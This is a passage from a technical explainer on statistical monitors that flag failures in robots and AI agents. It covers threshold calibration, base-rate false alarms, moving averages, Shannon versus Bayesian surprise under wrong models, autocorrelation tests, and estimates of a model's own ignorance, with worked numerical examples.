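Here s measures the smoothness and d is the number of quantities that describe the situation. With s = 1, halving the error takes at least eight times as much data when d = 1, and about 4,000 times as much when d = 10. Camera images have thousands of dimensions, so the method suits agents whose situations can be described by a few numbers.

A more practical repair divides each score by a learned estimate of how large scores usually are in that situation, then calibrates the ratio, as in *Super-Level-Set Regression* (2026). If the delivery robot's estimates are right, the ratio behaves the same on pavement and gravel, and one threshold is enough for both. If the estimate for gravel is too low, the overall false alarm rate stays at 1%, but the rate on gravel is higher.

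### Thresholds that change with the time step

Many tasks are quiet at some stages and noisy at others. A robot arm, for example, may move freely for a while and then make contact with an object. Designers of robot monitors therefore often let the threshold vary over the run. *Foresight* (2026), a failure detector for robot arms, uses

threshold at step t = μ_t + q × σ_t

where μ_t and σ_t are the average and the spread of the score at step t over a set of successful runs. To find q, the designer takes from each successful run the largest value of (score − μ_t)/σ_t, then applies the ranking rule to these maxima. Each run contributes one number, so α is now the chance that a normal run sets off any alarm at all, and a rate of 1% takes 99 successful runs.

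The threshold can be low at quiet stages and high at noisy ones. But the method assumes that step 50 falls at the same stage of the task in every run, so a slow robot may be at a noisy stage while the threshold is set for a quiet one. The guarantee also covers only new runs that are exchangeable with the calibration runs, as *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes for a similar monitor, so a new task can invalidate it.

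*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) also tried a simpler version that sets the false-alarm rate at each step separately, without taking the maximum over the run. It was more sensitive but gave more false alarms. With a 1% rate at each of 100 independent steps, 63% of normal runs would contain at least one false alarm.

### Long runs and rare failures

Agents often take far more than 100 steps. An alarm with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step goes off about ten times in a 10,000-step run, even when the model is correct. If the steps are independent, only about one such run in 22,000 has no alarms.

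Suppose one run in a hundred contains a real failure and the alarm always catches it. In a hundred runs, the overseer has to check about 1,000 false alarms and one true one. Knowing that a run had an alarm is little help in finding the failure, because nearly every run has one.

Computer security specialists have known about this problem since Stefan Axelsson described it for intrusion detection in 2000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats his example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that wrongly comes out positive for 1% of healthy people. In a million people, 100 are ill and about 10,000 healthy people test positive, so about 1% of the positives are real. The researchers ran into the same effect when their detector of malicious commands produced far more false alarms than they expected. According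 to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most intrusion detectors based on machine learning still had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred, and a few got down to one in a thousand.

If the robot's overseer spends five minutes on each alarm, checking the alarms from a hundred runs takes 83 hours and turns up one real failure. An overseer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 999 times in 1,000, so few people would be likely to keep reading them carefully. The security researchers nevertheless preferred extra false alarms, which human analysts could sift, to the risk of missing an attack. That is reasonable when the computers keep working while the analysts look through records. An agent that stops and waits at every alarm loses time to each false one, and it would stop about once every thousand steps.

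For half of the alarms to be real, there could be only one false alarm in a hundred runs, or one in a million steps. The designer can reach that rate by raising the threshold, but the alarm then misses more failures. The table shows this for the delivery robot with its single threshold.

| Threshold | False alarms in 10,000 steps | Chance of catching a 3 cm shift on one gravel step | Shift caught half the time on pavement |
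|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 cm | 100 | 91% | 16 times the spread |
| 2.576 cm | 10 | 66% | 26 times the spread |
| 4.417 cm | 0.01 | 8% | 44 times the spread |

In the last row, the alarm gives one false alarm in a million steps, but it is nearly useless for detecting brief faults of a few centimetres.

### Averaging over several steps

If a fault persists, the designer can detect it more easily by averaging the errors from several steps. When the noise is independent from step to step, the average of 25 errors has a fifth of the spread of a single error, while a constant shift keeps its full size. A shift as large as the normal spread is hard to see in a single error, but it is five times the spread of the 25-step average.

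Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated what this gains in speed for factory monitoring. Their score is a running average,

new average = λ × latest error + (1 − λ) × old average

where a smaller λ gives a longer memory, and λ = 1 means that the alarm judges each step alone. They adjusted the limits so that every version gave one false alarm per 500 steps on average, then calculated how many steps each needed to detect a lasting shift.

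| Shift, in normal spreads | λ = 1 (no averaging) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 201 | 48.2 | 29.3 |
| 1 | 54.6 | 11.1 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 7.26 | 3.61 | 5.99 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 1.73 | 3.11 |

Averaging detects a shift of one spread about five times faster than checking each error separately. It is slower for a shift of four spreads, because the old, normal errors hold the average down, and two extra steps may be too many for an agent about to hit something. It can also miss a fault that lasts a single step. A one-step jump of ten spreads moves a plain 25-step average by only two of the average's own standard deviations, which is inside the usual 1% limit.

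The calculation also assumes that the noise is independent from one step to the next. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) uses test disturbances whose errors have a correlation of up to 0.95 between one step and the next, to imitate faults such as dust on a camera lens. If a robot's ordinary noise had a correlation of 0.95, the 25-step average would have 83% of the spread of a single error instead of 20%. A limit set to give false alarms on 1% of windows under independent noise would then give them on about 53%.

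Averaging doesn't remove the imbalance between quiet and noisy situations either. If the delivery robot stays on each surface for long stretches, the 25-step averages have spreads of 0.02 cm on pavement and 0.2 cm on gravel, which is still a ratio of one to ten. A 1% threshold on the averages is 0.329 cm, which catches the 1 cm fault on pavement. However, all the false alarms still occur on gravel, and a 0.2 cm fault on pavement still goes unnoticed.

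Accumulating evidence over time is nevertheless a much cheaper way to reduce false alarms than raising a threshold on single steps. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review of the statistics of detecting changes, gives a lower limit on the average delay that holds when false alarms are rare:

average delay ≥ ln γ / KL

Here γ is the average number of steps between false alarms, and KL is the divergence, in nats, from the new behaviour of the world to the old. For the worn switch, which works 90% of the time instead of 99%, KL is 0.14 nats. The shortest possible delay is about 48 tries with one false alarm per thousand tries and about 96 with one per million, so cutting false alarms a thousandfold only doubles it. The simplest detector that gets close to this limit adds up the log ratio of each outcome's probability under the new and the old behaviour, so its designer must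 know the new behaviour in advance. Other versions estimate the new behaviour from incoming data and also approach the limit when false alarms are very rare, but their designer must still specify what kinds of change are possible, such as a different failure rate for the switch.

### A bound on the long-run rate of flags

Shannon surprise has a long-run guarantee of its own. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, designed a monitor for deployed AI systems that predicts a system's interactions with its surroundings, flags the surprising ones and keeps learning. They proved that, in the long run,

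probability of a flag at a given step ≤ (U + H*) / τ

where τ is the surprise threshold, H* is the average entropy of the interactions, and U is an upper limit on the model's average error in KL divergence, which comes from the monitor's learning objective. The proof uses Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative can exceed τ with a probability of at most its average divided by τ. Average surprise is entropy plus model error, so U + H* limits it from above. Learning can reduce U, but H* is the noise floor, and even a perfect model leaves a bound of H*/τ.

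The result assumes that the world does not change during the period, its average entropy stays constant, the model does not rule out anything that can happen, and learning never makes the expected objective worse. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that these conditions hold only approximately in deployment. Since a monitor for model failure is meant to catch changes in the world, the bound describes how often it fires between those changes. The result also requires that surprise never be negative. This always holds for discrete outcomes but can fail for continuous ones. On pavement, for example, the robot's most likely position has a surprise of −1.38 nats.

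How tight the bound is depends on the world. For a correct model of the sound switch, H* is 0.08 bits. With a threshold of 5 bits, the bound on the flag rate is 1.6%, and the true rate is 1%. For the fair die, H* is 3 bits. With a threshold of 3.5 bits, the bound is 86%, although no throw reaches the threshold. The designer would need a threshold of 3,000 bits to guarantee a flag rate of at most 0.1% for the die from this bound alone.

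The bound covers every flag, whether the model is right or wrong, so a low flag rate is no evidence that the model is right. The bound is also an average over situations, so all the flags could still come from the gravel.

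## Why Bayesian surprise misses errors that all models share

The delivery robot's false alarms come from gravel because the earlier scores are all calculated from the probability of an outcome, and large errors are common on gravel. Bayesian surprise measures how much an outcome changes the agent's beliefs about which model is right. If a large error on gravel doesn't change those beliefs, its score is zero.

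### Random sources stop being surprising

Modirshanechi and colleagues give a formula that makes this easy to see. For the version of Bayesian surprise that averages over the old beliefs,

Bayesian surprise = average of the models' Shannon surprises − Shannon surprise of the combined forecast

where the average weights each model by the agent's belief in it. Take the new cleaning robot's first slip in the kitchen. The kitchen model gives the slip 1 bit of surprise and the other three models give it 5.64 bits, so the average is 4.48 bits. The combined forecast gives 2.84 bits, and the difference is 1.65 bits. Now take a fair eight-sided die and an agent whose remaining models all agree that the die is fair. Every model gives each throw 3 bits, the combined forecast also gives 3 bits, and the difference is zero. The noise cancels without anyone having to estimate it.

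In Itti and Baldi's video experiment, Bayesian surprise scored 60% better than a map of local entropy at predicting where viewers looked, partly because the entropy map was high in many places at once. A light that blinks continually on a still background keeps setting off a detector of unusual flicker, but it causes Bayesian surprise only for a moment. A shower of randomly coloured pixels excites all the low-level detectors, but it also soon stops being surprising, as does the snow on Baldi's untuned television.

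How fast the score fades can be worked out for a fair coin whose rate of heads the agent does not know. After n tosses, the agent's uncertainty about the rate has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. The next toss moves its estimate by about 0.5/n, which is 1/√n of that standard deviation. The KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width is half the squared distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. The toss therefore scores about 1/(2n) nats, or 0.72/n bits. If the agent has to estimate k quantities instead of one, the average is

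average Bayesian surprise ≈ k / (2n) nats

If the agent initially treats every heads rate as equally likely, the first toss produces 0.28 bits of Bayesian surprise. After 100 tosses, a new one produces about 0.007 bits, and after 1,000, about 0.0007. Over the first 1,000 tosses, Shannon surprise adds up to roughly 1,000 bits and Bayesian surprise to between four and five.

The drawback is a run of false alarms at the start. An eight-sided die has seven unknown probabilities, so its score fades about seven times more slowly than the coin's. If the agent starts by treating every possible loading as equally likely, a fair die's average score stays above 0.1 bits for about the first 40 throws. A monitor with that threshold would keep going off until the agent had learned the die, and would do the same for the next unfamiliar one. A designer can switch the alarm off while the agent is learning,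 but that leaves the agent without an alarm when it knows least.

### Two wrong models of a coin

Suppose an agent has two models of a coin and considers them equally likely. The probability of heads is 10% in one model and 20% in the other. The coin actually lands heads 90% of the time.

The first toss comes up heads. The combined forecast gave heads a probability of 15%, so the Shannon surprise is 2.74 bits. The agent's belief in the 20% model rises from one half to two thirds, which is a Bayesian surprise of only 0.08 bits. Bayesian surprise falls to 0.06 bits after a second head and 0.04 after a third. By the tenth head in a row it is 0.0004 bits, because the agent is now almost certain that the coin lands heads 20% of the time.

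Its Shannon surprise, however, stays high. The model gives heads a 20% chance, so a head has a surprise of 2.32 bits and a tail 0.32. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time therefore averages 2.1 bits a toss, compared with 0.7 if the model were right. After ten tosses, the running sum of surprise minus entropy would typically be more than five standard deviations above zero, its expected value under the model.

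No threshold would let Bayesian surprise catch this error without also raising false alarms. With these two models, a head can never score more than 0.09 bits, whatever the agent believes, because the probabilities they give to heads differ only by a factor of two. The robot's harmless first slip in the kitchen scored about fifteen times that maximum.

Barto and colleagues describe the extreme case, adapting an example of Itti and Baldi's. An observer has only two models, and something happens to which each gives a probability of one in a thousand. The Shannon surprise is about 10 bits, but the Bayesian surprise is zero because the observer's beliefs don't change. Itti and Baldi present this as a strength, and call the observation a "false positive" for an outlier detector, since it doesn't help to choose between the models. They are right if one of the models is true, but if neither is,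 the observation may be the best evidence the agent will get that something is wrong. Barto and colleagues draw no conclusion about alarms from the example, and ask only which account better fits surprise in animals.

Bayesian surprise goes to zero when the agent has nothing left to learn about which of its models is best, even if the best one is still very bad. The coin is therefore a counterexample to the same article's claim, made in summarizing the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy theory, that Bayesian surprise becomes zero only when the model predicts perfectly.

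### Beliefs settle on the least bad model

Robert Berk proved in 1966 that when every model is wrong, beliefs generally concentrate on the model or models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth as data accumulate.

For a finite set of models and independent observations, the reason is short. Each observation multiplies the odds between two models A and B by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. In logarithms, the long-run average change per observation is

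average change in log odds of A against B = KL(p‖B) − KL(p‖A)

where p is the true distribution. If A is closer to the truth, the average is positive, and the odds in its favour grow exponentially. The coin's 20% model has an error of 1.65 bits a toss and the 10% model 2.54, so the log odds grow by 0.88 bits a toss. After 20 tosses they typically stand at about 200,000 to 1, and another head scores about a millionth of a bit. The result needs the agent to have given the least bad model some probability at the start. It does not need that model to be any good.

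The least bad model also depends on where the agent has been. In the house with the burst pipe, the kitchen and the study are both slippery, but each of the robot's four models allows for only one slippery room. Suppose the robot makes 100 moves in the kitchen and 50 in the study. Each move in the kitchen favours the kitchen model over the study model by 1.84 bits on average, and each move in the study favours the study model by the same amount, so the kitchen model ends up ahead by about 92 bits. The robot is then certain that the study is dry, although it slips on half its moves there. Each of those slips has 5.64 bits of Shannon surprise and practically no Bayesian surprise.

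The exception is an exact tie, where two wrong models fit the data equally well. If one model gives heads a 20% chance and the other 80%, and the coin is fair, each toss multiplies the odds by four in favor of one model or the other, and the agent never settles on either. Bayesian surprise rises to about 0.3 bits a toss whenever the odds return to even, which happens about 25 times in the first 1,000 tosses and less often after that. These bursts show that something is wrong, but they look much like those of an agent that is still learning.

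Agents built from neural networks seldom hold explicit beliefs over models. Engineers often train several copies of a network and use their disagreement as a stand-in, as in some of the curious agents described later. Copies that have learned the same mistake agree, so disagreement misses shared errors for the same reason Bayesian surprise does.

### Old evidence weighs against new

Bayesian surprise can also fail an agent that considers every possible value of the quantity it is estimating. Suppose the agent starts by treating every failure rate for a switch as equally likely, and the switch then fails once in every 100 tries. The Bayesian surprise of one more failure is 0.32 bits after 100 tries, 0.064 bits after 1,000 and 0.007 bits after 10,000. Its Shannon surprise rises slightly, from 5.7 bits to 6.6.

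If the switch now wears out and fails one time in ten, the agent will be slow to notice, because it assumes that the failure rate never changes and so averages the old behaviour with the new. After 10,000 tries with the switch in good condition and 1,000 with it worn, the agent estimates a failure rate of 1.8%.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, describe this as growing "stubborn". Their example is Samuel Ting's J particle, which lived unusually long for its class. They argue that one such observation would hardly change physicists' beliefs about particle lifetimes, so its Bayesian surprise could be low and the particle could be dismissed as an anomaly.

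Multiplying the score by n to undo the fading gives a score based on the forecast alone. For an agent estimating the centre of a bell curve of known width, the product is close to ½z² nats, where z is the error divided by the forecast's standard deviation. This is the Residual Information of the same error, so the corrected score also misses the wrong models that other forecast-based scores miss, such as the one for the robot that overshoots but scatters less.

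### Comparing the agent with a beginner

Two variants keep the score sensitive by comparing the experienced agent with one that has seen nothing.

Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, start from a world that can change abruptly. In their example a friend walks to a coffee shop each day and arrives at about the same time, until a new bridge opens and she starts arriving earlier. They assume that at each step there is a fixed probability c of a change. When a change comes, the world draws new parameters from the agent's original beliefs, the prior, with no regard to the old parameters. The score is then

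Bayes factor surprise S = probability of o under the prior / probability of o under current beliefs

A value above 1 means that the observation was more probable under the agent's prior than under its current beliefs. Its logarithm is the Shannon surprise under current beliefs minus the Shannon surprise under the prior, so the value is a likelihood ratio with the prior as the reference model.

Liakoni and colleagues show that S controls how exact Bayesian updating should respond:

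γ = mS / (1 + mS), with m = c / (1 − c)

new beliefs = (1 − γ) × old beliefs updated with o + γ × prior updated with o

In their model, γ is the probability that the world changed at the current step, given what the agent has just seen. When γ is small, the agent adds the new observation to what it knows. When γ is close to 1, the agent forgets its past and starts again from the new observation. The memory needed for the exact calculation grows with every step, so they derive three approximations that use a fixed amount of memory.

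Suppose an agent has settled on a 1% failure rate for its switch and believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a change at each try. A beginner with no idea of the rate gives a failure a probability of one half, so a failure has S = 50 and γ is about 5%. After two failures in a row, the probability that the switch has changed is about 77%. A sound switch with a 1% failure rate takes about 10,000 tries on average to fail twice in a row, and a worn one with a 10% failure rate takes about 110.

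The full update even detects a loaded die that always shows a five, which none of the corrected scores could tell from a fair one. The first five has S = 1, because a beginner who considers all loadings equally likely gives each face a probability of one eighth, as the settled agent does. But the agent keeps a small weight on the possibility that the die changed recently, and each further five makes that more likely. After eight fives in a row, the odds are more than three to one that the die has changed. An alarm would have to use this accumulated belief, since S never rises above 1 during the run.

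Gijsen, Grundei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural surprise in somatosensory Bayesian learning*, explain the idea behind the other variant, confidence-corrected surprise, with a drop of rain. The drop is surprising only to somebody who was committed to the belief that the sky was clear. Faraji and colleagues, who proposed the measure in 2018, put confidence into the score:

confidence-corrected surprise = sum over all models M of P(M) × log₂ [ P(M) / P_flat(M | o) ]

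P(M) is the agent's current belief, and P_flat(M | o) is the belief of a beginner who started with equal belief in every model and has seen only this observation. The score is high when the agent is sure of something and the observation alone is evidence against it. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that, in a world without changes, the score equals Shannon surprise plus Bayesian surprise plus the agent's confidence (the negative entropy of its beliefs), minus a term that does not depend on the agent's current beliefs.

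The table gives both scores for the switch that fails once in 100 tries, with the confidence-corrected score in bits.

| Tries so far | Bayes factor, failure | Bayes factor, success | Confidence-corrected, failure | Confidence-corrected, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 0.51 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 0.51 | 11.8 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.51 | 13.6 | 6.9 |

Neither score fades with experience, but the confidence-corrected score keeps rising for both successes and failures because the agent grows more confident. If a designer set the threshold at 6 bits after 1,000 tries, when a success scored 5.3 bits, the alarm would later go off every time the switch worked. The difference between a failure and a success stays at about 6 to 6.6 bits, so the threshold has to rise with the agent's confidence.

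Both variants also depend on the beginner's prior. Suppose the robot's position error has a standard deviation of 1 cm, and its latest error is 4 cm. If the designer's prior allows a fault to shift the position by anything up to 10 cm either way, S is 374, and with c at one in 1,000 the probability of a change is 27%. If the prior allows shifts of up to 10 metres, the beginner's probability is spread so thinly that S is 3.7 and the probability of a change is 0.4%. Wang, Zeng and colleagues argue that suitable priors are often hard to construct and subjective. Their alternative tracks an estimate of mutual information over a batch of observations.

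A harder limit is that the beginner chooses from the same models as the expert. For the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, an agent settled on the 20% model gives heads a probability of 0.20, and a beginner with both models gives them 0.15, so each head has S = 0.75 and counts as evidence that nothing has changed. The confidence-corrected score makes the same error, giving 0.58 bits for a head and 1.09 for a tail. The coin therefore scores lower on average than it would if the 20% model were right. The variants detect changes from one model in the set to another. For the worn switch, a prior over all failure rates was enough to bring the fault inside the set, so the agent could learn it.

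### Beliefs about models and beliefs about hidden states

"Bayesian surprise" also refers to a score that behaves quite differently. Many agents with learned world models compress each camera image into a latent state, a short code for what is going on at that moment. The model forecasts the next latent state before the image arrives, and a network then infers the state again using the image. Work on such agents often uses "Bayesian surprise" for the KL divergence between the forecast and the inferred state. Elsewhere, *Active Fovea-Based Vision Through Computationally-Effective Model-Based Prediction* credits Itti and Baldi with a score of this form, in which the uncertain quantity is a hidden variable inferred from the current view.

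*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* splits Shannon surprise into Bayesian surprise and a remainder. The same split applies to hidden states, where Bayesian surprise is the divergence between the old and new beliefs about the state.

Suppose the latent state records which face of the eight-sided die is up. Each face has a probability of one eighth before the throw, and the state is certain afterwards, so the divergence is 3 bits, equal to the Shannon surprise. Every later throw also scores 3 bits, because knowing one throw does not help to predict another. A threshold of 1 bit would therefore give a false alarm on every throw.

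Whether Bayesian surprise fades with repeated observation depends on whether the hidden quantity stays the same from one step to the next. A die's loading stays the same, so repeated throws give a more precise estimate of it and the score fades as 1/n, but the face that is up can change with each throw, so its score need not fade. *Modeling the arousal potential* describes surprise fading with repeated exposure, but it assumes that the observations all come from the same hidden state.

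The latent score also shares the strengths of Shannon surprise. For an agent settled on the 20% model of the coin, with a latent state that records heads or tails, each head scores 2.32 bits. The score averages 2.1 bits instead of the expected 0.7, which reveals the error that the belief-based score missed. Like Shannon surprise, the latent score still misses the loaded die.

In practice the score may fall anywhere between zero and the Shannon surprise, depending on what the latent state records. If the state records which room the robot is in but not the die on the table, the throws add nothing to the divergence and all their surprise is counted in the second term. Training largely determines what the state records, so two networks with the same design could respond differently to the same die.

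The network also infers the state only approximately. The two terms then add up to the variational free energy, which Barto and colleagues note is never less than the Shannon surprise. The excess measures the inference error. That error may be large on images unlike any in training, and the divergence alone can then be higher or lower than its exact value. This matters for the alarm of Zollicoffer and colleagues, which compares latent states in a learned world model. A later section describes that alarm and its results.

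## Limits on separating noise from ignorance with data

Bayesian surprise and the scores built on Shannon surprise miss different errors. Even a better score could not catch every error, because part of the difficulty lies in the data. How much a monitor can learn about the cause of an unlikely observation depends on what the agent observes and on whether the same situation recurs.

### Noise depends on what the agent observes

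Someone who knew the exact position, speed and spin of a coin as it left the hand could predict the toss better than chance, although a coin toss is the usual example of noise. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses this example to argue that the line between noise and ignorance is clear only within a chosen model. Reliability engineers made the same point earlier. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a model that tracks more hidden variables can sometimes explain what a simpler model treats as irreducible noise.

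Suppose the cleaning robot slips on half its kitchen moves because half the tiles are wet. If it cannot see which tiles are wet, each move carries 1 bit of noise, and more driving will not reduce that noise. With a camera that shows the wet tiles, it can predict every slip. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty together, describes measuring something more and adding it to the model's input as the practical way to reduce noise.

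Write z for the extra observation. The entropy of the outcome then splits into two parts:

H(o) = H(o | z) + I(o ; z)

H(o | z) is the noise that remains when the agent knows z, and the mutual information I(o ; z) is how much knowing z lowers the average surprise. In the kitchen, H(o) is 1 bit, H(o | z) is zero and I(o ; z) is 1 bit. A model that forecasts a slip with a probability of 50% is therefore exactly right for the robot without the camera, but wrong for the robot with the camera, where its average surprise is 1 bit per move higher than necessary, although the slips are the same.

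So a monitor should ask whether the agent's own observations, including its memory of the past, would allow better predictions than its model makes.

### A source that alternates

Suppose a source prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the agent models it as a fair coin. As with the loaded die, the model gives every outcome the same probability, so Shannon surprise is always 1 bit, and surprise minus entropy and Residual Information are always zero. The running sum Z is undefined because the model predicts the same surprise for every outcome, which makes the formula divide zero by zero.

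Bayesian surprise also fails to distinguish an alternating sequence from coin flips. An agent that considers every possible rate of ones soon settles on 50%, and its surprise score fades just as it would for a real coin. In all the agent's models, outcomes are independent of each other, so none of them describes alternation, and more data only makes the agent more confident in 50%.

A model that used the previous outcome would predict the next one with certainty. The fair-coin model therefore has an error of 1 bit per step, nearly five times that of the worn switch.

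### Testing the errors for a leftover pattern

If a model is right, nothing the agent has already seen can help it predict the next error. A monitor can test this regardless of how surprising the outcomes are. Wang and colleagues used a standard correlation test from time-series analysis, the Box–Pierce test, on images.

The monitor first divides each error by the standard deviation that the model forecast. For the fair-coin model this gives +1 for every 1 and −1 for every 0. It then calculates the autocorrelation at lag l, which is the average product of errors l steps apart, and adds up the squares:

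Q = d × (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_L²)

Here d is the number of outcomes, ρ_l is the autocorrelation at lag l, and L is the largest lag the designer includes. If the errors are uncorrelated (white noise), Q averages about L.

In the alternating source, neighbouring errors always have opposite signs, so ρ₁ is −1. With L = 1, Q is 20 after 20 outcomes. For a fair coin, Q exceeds 3.84 in about 6% of runs of that length and reaches 20 in about one run in 260,000.

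The test covers only correlations, and only at the lags the designer includes. Wang and colleagues wanted to check a stricter condition, that the expected error is zero whatever came before, but that is hard to test, so they tested for zero correlation instead. Errors can be uncorrelated and still be predictable from earlier outputs. For example, a source could print the results of two fair coin tosses as 0s and 1s, then print 0 if they agreed and 1 if they differed, and repeat this forever. Any two of its outputs are independent, so every autocorrelation is zero in the long run. Yet every third output is determined by the two before it, and the fair-coin model has an average error of a third of a bit per step.

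A test on groups of three would detect the pattern in that source, but a source with a longer rule could pass it. The binary digits of π have so far passed the usual statistical tests for a fair coin, yet a program that computes π predicts every digit. A monitor can detect a pattern in supposed noise, but no amount of testing can rule one out.

Including more lags also weakens the test, because each extra lag adds random variation to Q. On images, Wang and colleagues kept only the lags that correspond to vertical neighbours, where they expected a pattern. Their good results depend partly on the test images. The test detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.95 even when it used a simple linear model of CIFAR-10 and no deep network. They concluded that the usual image collections differ in simple local texture, so a high score on them need not mean that a method recognizes unfamiliar objects.

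Over a long run, by contrast, a model that is good enough for the robot's task may still fail the test. Correcting for a correlation of 0.05 between neighbouring errors would improve predictions very little, but Q would be expected to pass 3.84 after about 1,500 steps.

### One outcome per situation

The alternating source gives the agent thousands of outcomes in what looks like the same situation, but real-world agents seldom get so many. A delivery robot that records its situation precisely, as in the earlier case of exact speeds, sees only one outcome per situation.

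Suppose such a robot slips on half its moves. In one world, every situation has a 50% chance of a slip. In another, each situation has a fixed outcome, but the outcomes are scattered so finely that one situation's outcome doesn't help predict its neighbour's. If the robot meets each situation only once, its records look the same in both worlds. A 50% forecast is the best possible in the first world, but in the second it is 1 bit per move worse than a perfect forecast.

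Barber (2020) proved a limit of this kind in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* She considered a confidence interval for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome in a new situation, and required it to be valid for every data distribution. She assumed that no exact situation has a positive probability of occurring, so none repeats. The interval must then contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least as often as the stated confidence level. Even if every true probability is 50%, the interval must therefore often extend to 0 or 1.

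Her formula gives the smallest possible average length of a 90% interval, which is 0.9 when the true probability is 50% everywhere, 0.5 when it is 10%, and 0.05 when it is 1%. More observations do not reduce these minimums. The interval can be short for rare events because an event that almost never happens must have a low probability in nearly every situation.

Barber's requirement was mild, since the interval has to be right only on average over situations. To do better, a designer has to assume that nearby situations are similar. Most learning methods assume this in some way. A decision tree, for example, gives all the cases in one branch the same probability. If the designer knows how smoothly the probabilities vary, the interval shrinks as data accumulate, at the slow rates that an earlier section gave for local thresholds. If the designer assumes too much smoothness, the interval is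 too short and contains the true probability less often than claimed. If the designer assumes too little, the interval at a given point is generally longer than the true smoothness would allow.

The theorem still allows a monitor to detect some model failures. If the model forecasts a 50% chance of slipping and the robot slips on 90% of its moves, the slip rate shows that the model is wrong. But if the slip rate matches the forecast, the monitor cannot conclude that the remaining variation is noise.

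### Training a model to report its own ignorance

Some methods try to train a model to output an estimate of its own ignorance. For a coin, an ordinary network outputs one number, the probability of heads. A second-order network outputs a curve showing how plausible each probability is, and the width of the curve represents the network's ignorance. Training adjusts either network to reduce a loss, a score of how badly its output fits the observed outcomes.

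*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) showed that a common loss rewards false certainty. This loss averages the usual prediction loss over the network's curve of possible rates. Suppose a coin has landed heads three times in four tosses. A learner that started with all rates equally plausible and used Bayes' theorem would have a wide curve and an average loss of 0.95 bits on those tosses. A learner that puts all its weight on exactly 75% has a loss of 0.81 bits. Training therefore pushes the network towards complete certainty after only four tosses.

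Designers usually add a penalty for moving away from a flat curve, multiplied by a constant λ. The best curve is then the one a Bayesian learner would have after 1/λ tosses with the same share of heads. With λ = 0.1, the network reports the same ignorance as that learner would after ten tosses, whether it was trained on ten or ten million. The reported ignorance therefore depends mostly on the designer's choice of λ.

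*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs et al., 2023) gives a general negative result and concludes that there seems to be no loss that makes honest reporting of ignorance the best strategy, in the way that ordinary losses reward honest probabilities. The difficulty arises even with a single coin. One learner may be sure that the coin is fair, while another knows that it has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Both expect heads with a probability of 50%. If the loss compares a report with one toss, any given report has the same expected loss for both learners, so the same report is best for both.

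A Bayesian agent avoids this problem because it calculates its ignorance from its prior and the rules of probability, without using a loss function. But the result depends on the prior and the model set. Bengs and colleagues point out that there is no true value to compare it with, and that giving a learner more models to choose from increases its ignorance even though the data are the same.

### Two outcomes from the same situation

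A second toss of the same coin distinguishes the two learners. The two tosses always match if the coin has identical sides, but only half the time if it is fair. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) bases a training method on this difference.

They train a model on pairs of independent outcomes from the same situation and let it see the first outcome when it predicts the second. If the model already knows the true probabilities, the first outcome is no help. If it doesn't, the first outcome carries information, and the model learns to use it. The size of the change gives an estimate of the model's error:

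estimated squared error = p(o) × [ p(o again | o) − p(o) ]

Suppose half of a set of coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%, and the model can't tell them apart. It correctly gives heads a probability of 50% overall. If a coin lands heads once, the probability that the same coin lands heads again is 82%, so the estimate is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. Each coin's true probability of heads is 0.4 away from the forecast, and 0.4² is also 0.16. For a set of fair coins, the estimate would be zero.

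Johnson and colleagues proved that the estimate is right on average if the model's forecasts for pairs are well calibrated, meaning they match observed frequencies. They also showed that a separate set of pairs can correct an imperfect model without assumptions about how the probabilities vary. Barber's result does not apply here because it assumes that situations never repeat.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would give each label, so disagreement between people was the noise and the model's distance from the true shares was its error. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the middle of each picture. The table compares each method's estimated squared error with its actual squared error.

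| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network (second-order loss) | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Best network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its estimate stayed the same, because all eight networks had lost the same information.

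Johnson and colleagues also tested an agent that takes shortcuts across a small simulated frozen lake, where part of the ice is unsafe. The agent learned from experts who always knew where the unsafe patch was, but it could see the patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, the agent's estimate of its own error was high for paths that might cross it, and the agent used a rule based on that estimate to choose a safe path. Ordinary forecasts of what an expert would do didn't show this danger, because many paths were plausible anyway.

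The method needs two independent outcomes from the same situation. A simulator can provide them by restarting from a saved state, but a robot on a street can't return to an earlier state. Consecutive outcomes can't replace them. In the alternating source, a 1 never follows a 1, so the formula gives 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25, which is impossible for a squared error. If the designer could rerun the source from the same step, the two outcomes would always match, and the formula would correctly give 0.25.

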